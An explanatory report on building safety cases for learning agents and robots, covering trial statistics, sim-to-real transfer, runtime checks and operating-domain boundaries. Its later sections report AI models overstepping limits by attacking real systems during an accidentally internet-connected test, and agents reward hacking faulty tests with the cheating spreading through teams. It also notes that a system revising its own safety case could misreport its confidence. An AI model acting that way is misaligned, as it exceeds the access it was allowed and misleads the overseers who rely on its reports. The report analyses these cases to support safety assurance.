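Near the obstacle, the interval for the success rate runs from about 51% to 64%, so these trials don't prove that the vehicle falls short of 60%. Imrie and colleagues are still right to count the result as a failure, because the developer of a safety case has to show that the vehicle meets the requirement. By that standard, the random trials count as a failure too.

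The evidence on collisions is better. For the developers' tests, the interval runs from about 6% to 9%, which is below the limit of 10%. Near the obstacle, it runs from 4% to 11%, so 250 missions were too few to show that the collision rate is below the limit. The published rate of 7.56% in 1,000 missions would mean 75.6 collisions, so either the number of missions or the percentage is slightly wrong.

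The exposure requirement has the weakest support because it limits every mission, while the test results are only averages. An average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones shows only that at most 15.94 ÷ 21, or 76%, of missions spent 21 or more steps there. The true share is probably much lower, but it could easily be substantial. For example, if the missions that ended at the goal or in a collision averaged 5 unsafe steps, those that ended with a flat battery must have averaged about 39, nearly twice the limit.

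Even the averages are hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how much exposure varied between missions. In the earlier example, with 10 steps on most missions and 70 on the rest, the standard deviation is 18 steps. If exposure varied that much in the goods vehicle's missions near the obstacle, the interval for their average would run from about 21 to 26 steps. The average exposure there probably exceeded 20 steps, though a larger spread could change that.

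The developers could fix most of this without running another mission by reporting how many missions exceeded 20 steps, provided they kept the count for each one. If the requirement covers every mission, a single count of 21 shows that the agent fails it. If the cargo's owner can accept a few damaged loads, a better requirement would be that at most 5% of missions exceed 20 steps. A thousand missions could establish that if no more than about 35 of them exceed the limit.

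### How many trials without a failure are enough

The formula for the interval does not work when testers see no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. Testers can instead use the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each trial fails with probability p. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3 ÷ n.

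The number of trials rises if the testers see failures:

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure probability | Trials needed for 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ n | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ n | 4,740 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ n | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Benchmarks rarely need numbers like these, since they only compare algorithms. If a policy from Tomilin and colleagues completed all 128 test episodes without a violation, its violation rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

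The rule applies only if the trials are independent, the policy stays the same, the detector catches every failure and the trials resemble the use that the claim describes. Testers should also fix the number of trials in advance, so they can't stop when the results look favorable. If engineers retrain the robot after a failure, it has a new policy and the trial count restarts at zero.

A robot also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that bumps into someone on exactly 1 trip in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a bump. At 1 in 3,000 the chance is 37%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 74%. An agent tends to use up its whole cost limit, so if the hospital wants to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 1,000, it should train the robot with a limit closer to 1 in 10,000.

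Mestres and colleagues likewise suggest tightening the training limit by a margin to allow for errors in estimating the cost. Their method has a mathematical guarantee, but their experiments used fewer episodes per update than the guarantee requires. The finished policy may therefore exceed the cost limit set in the training software, so it still needs its own tests.

To support a claim of 1 bump in 10,000 trips, the delivery robot would need to complete 30,000 trips without a bump, which would take 600 days at 50 trips a day. A simulator could run them overnight, but the result would apply only to the simulated corridor.

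The coding-agent claim described earlier is much harder to test, because its 1 in 10,000 is the probability of unacceptable harm over three months. Each trial is a three-month deployment, so direct evidence would take 30,000 harmless deployments, or 7,500 years of use. A thousand companies running the same agent at once would need seven and a half years, and faults in their products could still surface later. Counting individual tasks instead doesn't make the claim easier to test. If the agent does 1,000 tasks in three months, each task can have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of causing harm, and testers would need 30 million harmless tasks.

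Developers who make such claims usually have to combine several safeguards. Suppose the delivery robot's policy fails to avoid a person in at most 1 encounter in 100, and its override fails to stop the robot in at most 1 case in 100. Developers can support each figure with only about 300 trials without a failure. If the two fail independently, both fail in at most 1 encounter in 10,000.

But a dark corridor could blind the sensors that the policy and the override both depend on. If the override fails in one in ten of the cases where the policy has failed, the combined failure rate is 1 in 1,000. To rule this out, testers have to try the override in 300 situations where the policy fails. If the policy fails once in 100 encounters, collecting those situations would take about 30,000 encounters, as many as testing the whole robot directly. Testers would need fewer encounters if engineers could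 find out what makes the policy fail and stage it.

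## When the agent operates in a different environment from the one described

Thirty thousand trips without a bump are good evidence of safety only while the robot works in similar conditions. The simulator may have been wrong from the start, for example because simulated crowds clear faster than real ones. The environment may change, as when the hospital closes a second corridor and sends everyone through the first. Or the robot may leave its stated context because a porter sends it to another floor. These failures need different remedies, so a safety case has to address each one separately.

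### How small simulator errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's real cost can be from its simulated cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, state it as follows, building on work by Kearns and Singh from 2002:

|C − C̃| ≤ (c_max ÷ (1 − γ)) × (ε₀ + γε ÷ (1 − γ))

C is the policy's expected discounted cost in the real environment, C̃ is the same quantity in the simulator, and c_max is the highest possible cost of one step. ε₀ is the simulator's error in the starting states, and ε is its error in the transitions. If the simulator gives a crowd a 50% chance of clearing and the true chance is 49.9%, the transition error in that state is 0.001.

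Suppose the starting states are right, the average transition error is 0.001 and c_max is 1:

| γ | Approximate number of steps that count | Largest possible error in the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 |

A task ten times as long can have an error about a hundred times as large, because the simulated and real trips can diverge at any step, and every step after that can add to the error.

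The error grows more slowly if the unsafe event can happen only once. The simulated probability of a collision can then be wrong by at most the number of steps times ε. For a trip of 60 steps and an ε of 0.001, that is up to 6 percentage points, while the hospital's limit is 0.1%. To bring the possible error down to a tenth of the limit, the engineers would need an ε of about 1 in 600,000, which is more precise than a porter can measure by timing crowds for a few days.

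These are worst cases. An error matters only if it changes later costs, so simulating the wrong wall colour may do no harm, while simulating the wrong braking distance could do a lot. Errors can also cancel out. But the lemma assumes that the simulator and the real environment assign costs in the same way. If the simulated bumper detects every knock and the real one doesn't, the resulting difference in cost has to be added to the formula's result.

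### Testing a new policy on the old policy's trips

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, starts with a baseline policy that already works safely in the deployment environment. Engineers train a candidate replacement in a simulator, then use the baseline's real trips to estimate what the candidate would have cost. They don't need to measure the simulator's error.

Suppose the baseline drives through one crowd in ten and the candidate would drive through one in five. The candidate is twice as likely to drive through, so each recorded trip on which the baseline did so counts double. Each trip on which the baseline waited counts about 0.89 times (0.8 ÷ 0.9). In 1,000 crowds, the baseline drives through 100 and bumps into two people. Those two bumps count as four, so the hospital learns, without letting the candidate drive, that it would cause four bumps on average.

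The method has no data on actions that the baseline never takes. If the baseline always waits, the hospital can't use the baseline's trips to evaluate a candidate that sometimes drives through. On trips with many decisions, the ratios multiply, so a few unusual trips could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the combined ratio, at about 2.7 in the experiments, and trains candidates to stay close to the baseline.

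The test works like a series of bets. The hospital starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each trip that the cost will be below the limit. If the true average cost is at or above the limit, the odds don't favour the hospital, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A stake that reaches 20 is therefore strong evidence that the policy meets the limit.

With a limit of 1 bump in 1,000 trips and the largest bets Dejavu allows, each trip without a bump multiplies the stake by about 1.0005, and each bump halves it. If the hospital tested a policy on its own trips, the stake would reach 20 after about 6,000 trips without a bump. That is twice as many as the 3,000 trips needed when the hospital fixes the test's length in advance, but the hospital can check the result after every trip and stop as soon as the policy passes. A bump adds about 1,400 trips but doesn't end the test. Judging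 a candidate from the baseline's trips takes longer, because one bump can count up to 2.7 times. The hospital would need about 16,000 trips without a bump, or almost 11 months at 50 trips a day.

### A guarantee for an unlimited series of updates

If every test had a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, those chances could add up to 100% after 20 tests. Dejavu instead divides a fixed total among all future tests. The period under the first baseline gets half of the total, the next gets a sixth and the next a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than the whole, however many updates there are. When a candidate passes, its share also goes to later tests, because a safe candidate hasn't used up any of the allowance for mistakes. The result is:

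P(any deployed policy ever exceeds the cost limit) ≤ α₀ + α

Here α₀ is the allowed probability that the first policy was unsafe, and α is the total for all later tests. Tangri and Calliess used 2.5% and 7.5%, which gives 10% over the system's whole life.

They tried the method on three tasks, with 20 runs of each. The "real" environment was a second simulator that they had deliberately made different from the first:

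| Task | Difference from the training simulator | Cost limit | Weight kept after capping | Largest possible underestimate of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run without exceeding a speed limit | Motors respond 10–30% more strongly | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Reach goals while avoiding hazards | The same, and each action takes effect one step late | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Cross a frozen lake while avoiding ice | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

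Dejavu stayed within its 10% bound on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older test of the same kind was also safe but hardly improved on the first policy. An algorithm that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. A method that trains cautiously across many simulators stayed safe but needed separate tuning for each environment.

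The last two columns show a gap in the proof, which assumes that the cap never takes effect and so the weight kept is always 1. Capping makes a candidate look safer than it is, and Tangri and Calliess give a formula for how much. The last column applies this formula, assuming that the weight kept is the same at every step. In the first task, the test could in principle have underestimated the cost by four times the limit. Separate measurements of the deployed policies suggest that no underestimate that large occurred, but the guarantee doesn't strictly cover these experiments.

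A poor simulator makes candidates slower to pass but doesn't weaken Dejavu's guarantee. The guarantee does depend on the real cost signal, so a bumper switch that misses children would make this test unreliable too. It also holds only if trips are independent and the real environment stays the same. If the hospital rebuilds the corridor, the old trips no longer show what the candidate would do there.

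### A safety check that adapts to traffic

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, deals with changing environments by checking each action before the vehicle takes it. The policy proposes an action, and a separate program estimates its risk from the distance to other vehicles or the edge of the road. If the risk is too high, the program substitutes a safer action. The highest risk it allows is:

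allowed risk = (remaining risk budget ÷ remaining steps) × g

The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With a budget of 20 for 250 steps and g equal to 1, the vehicle may take a risk of 0.08 at the first step.

If the check works as intended, the formula lets each action use at most an equal share of the remaining budget. The share left for each later step therefore never shrinks, and only the traffic factor g can make the check stricter. For example, a vehicle that took no risks for 125 steps could take a risk of 0.16 at the next one. This contradicts Tomashevskiy's statement that the check becomes stricter as the vehicle uses up its budget.

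The experiments covered four simulated driving tasks: merging, driving on a highway, crossing a junction and following a racetrack. Across all of them, the check cut the average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%. Averaging the published results by how much the traffic changed gives a less favourable picture:

| Change in traffic | Collision rate without the check | Collision rate with the check |
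|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.15% |
| Mild | 7.4% | 0.35% |
| Average | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| High | 8.2% | 1.0% |

The check reduced collisions at every level of change, but even with it, collisions were about seven times as common under high change as under none. A safety case based only on steady traffic would greatly understate the risk. For merging under high change, the collision rate was 2.5% without the check and 2.0% with it, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

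Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the experiments used short training, few runs and simple measures of how traffic was changing. They also compared the adaptive check only with having no check. A fixed safety distance might have prevented as many collisions, so the results don't show how much adapting helped. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that a sufficiently safe action is always available, but a car with vehicles close on every side may not have one.

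### Safety cases that update during operation

In a dynamic safety case, the stated confidence changes as conditions change. Bragg and Habli take the idea from a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli, who wanted the case to be formal enough for software to update parts of it. Injury counts reveal a problem only after someone has been hurt, so to give useful warnings the software has to monitor signs that come before an accident. For the delivery robot, these might include more emergency stops or longer-lasting crowds.

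Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, built a prototype for a self-parking car. They analysed what could make its object detector fail, such as fog, rain or poor light. They put these causes into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on its causes. When the car's sensors detect rain, the software recalculates how likely the detector is to work.

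Suppose the delivery robot's software misses 5% of crowds overall but 15% in the dark. When the light sensor registers darkness, confidence that the software will detect the next crowd should fall from 95% to 85%. The robot exceeds its limit of 1 bump per 1,000 trips if the software misses more than one crowd in seven (about 14%), so it should stop relying on its normal policy in the dark.

The updated confidence is only as reliable as the probabilities in the network. In the parking prototype, experts supply many of the initial values, which engineers can later refine with data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let software learn the limits of the car's operating conditions from simulated trips. One learned rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same light, fog and rain. An engineer would probably reject these rules at once, but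 software that updated the safety case automatically might adopt them.

Bragg and Habli discuss going further and letting a learning system produce its own safety argument and evidence, which they call "highly contentious". They see a reason to consider it: people may be unable to explain what the system has learned. Even the developers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, couldn't explain many of its moves. But a system that can revise its own case could also revise the definition of "safe". If the delivery robot earned reward only while in service, training could favour reports of high confidence over accurate ones. A reasonable compromise is to let the software lower its confidence or tighten a limit by itself, but require an independent person to approve any change that relaxes the case.

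### Recognising the edge of the operating context

Stage 7 of SACE covers what happens when a system leaves its operating context. Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to show that the system recognises the boundary of that context, stays safe while crossing it, and has a strategy for minimising risk once outside it.

Recognising the boundary is hard because the system may have no sensor for the condition that defines it. A car with a rainfall limit but no rainfall gauge might use its automatic wipers switching to high speed as the signal, provided they switch below the limit. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit to allow for slow or inaccurate readings. The boundary can also be vague. An agricultural robot that can work in rain but not snow has to decide when sleet counts as snow.

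The best condition to monitor is often the one that directly causes the danger. Osborne and Hawkins would therefore have a robot check for covered lenses and lost grip rather than for rain. A sensor that detects a covered lens may be simpler and more reliable than one that predicts rain. Osborne and Hawkins also recommend checking that the response worked, for example that a robot slowed down after receiving the command to do so.

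A system near the boundary can switch back and forth too quickly. If the limit is 11 lux and clouds keep passing, the robot may repeatedly slow down and speed up. Engineers can prevent this by setting a higher threshold for returning to normal, such as 15 lux. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to consider whether a system could react too early, too late or by mistake when it approaches, crosses or re-enters the boundary.

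### Handing control to a person

When the system reaches the boundary of its domain, it may hand control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues describe this with a model of four states, defined by whether the system is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. In their model, some changes of state should never happen, such as switching on autonomous operation outside the domain. They classify switching it off there as a change that "should be safe", but this holds only if somebody takes over or the machine can safely stop.

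People can take a long time to regain control. Hawkins and colleagues report a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over from automation, in which time a car at 110 km/h travels more than a kilometre. People are also poor at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose skills they seldom practise. A handover usually comes in difficult conditions, when those skills matter most. A supervisor can also make things worse by overriding a safe action that looks wrong.

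Bragg and Habli suggest that a car might sometimes be safer keeping control until its speed or the conditions make a handover possible. The safety case would then have to cover a period of autonomous driving outside the stated domain.

### Reduced domains and the lack of a safe state

Engineers can define a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions in which a system can keep working safely after a fault. If a passenger shuttle's long-range sensors fail, for example, it can drive slowly to a safe place using its short-range ones. Engineers can also reduce what the system does. At emergency roadworks, a self-driving car might keep its speed but only hold its lane, leaving everything else to the driver.

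Each reduced domain needs its own evidence. A policy trained only at normal speed might behave badly at low speed, even though low speed seems safer. A slow shuttle also creates a new hazard if other vehicles come up behind it quickly.

Bragg and Habli's argument ends with a fail-safe state, but some systems may not have one. A drone over the sea, for example, can't simply land. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, an insulin pump that loses its connection to patients' records keeps its current rate until the connection returns or a nurse intervenes. This prevents a change based on missing information, but keeping the same rate can become dangerous if a patient's blood sugar is falling, and stopping the insulin could also be dangerous.

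SACE therefore calls for a minimum-risk strategy, which can be followed even when no option is safe. A submersible that sinks too deep can rise back into its domain. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can point its solar panels at the sun and wait for instructions. For the delivery robot, the strategy might be to move slowly to the nearest wall, away from exits, and call a porter. Engineers should probably program this behaviour directly, because a learned policy is least predictable in situations unlike those in its training.

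The choice of strategy also depends on who bears the risk. Hawkins and colleagues note that a car's engineers usually decide what is acceptable for its passengers and other road users. They want developers to record and communicate the reasons for such decisions.

### A test that was connected to the real internet

A language-model agent can leave its stated environment through a network connection. In July 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* that several Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

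According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access. But Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Omitting these safeguards may be reasonable in a sealed test environment, but here it made the mistake about the environment more dangerous.

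The false description doesn't fully explain the behaviour. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

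In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during both evaluations and internal use. A sealed test environment can't prevent such actions during internal use, where agents may need real websites to do their work. The safety case for a test should treat "no internet access" as a claim that needs evidence, such as a network check that the agent can't control. The safety case for work on real websites should state which sites the agent may change and what enforces that limit.

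### Agents that see one another's work

The environment can also change because other agents are working in it. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, a form of reward hacking. When agents worked alone, 7% of them broke this rule.

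Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of which teammates' code had passed the tests. In the first round, 33% cheated, although the record was still empty, so no agent had seen a teammate cheat. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the cheating to a sentence in the teams' instructions about accepting any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

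Seeing other agents' work had a separate effect on cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. A low individual rate is therefore weak evidence that a team won't cheat. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 69%, and the others could then copy it.

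A developer who tested one agent alone could accurately report that it cheated 7% of the time, but that figure would be weak evidence of how often the same agent would cheat in a team. For agents like these, the description of the environment has to include the exact instructions, the number of teammates and what each agent can see of the others' work. If the hospital used several scheduling agents with a shared log, it should test them together, including with a log that already contains a bad decision marked as accepted.
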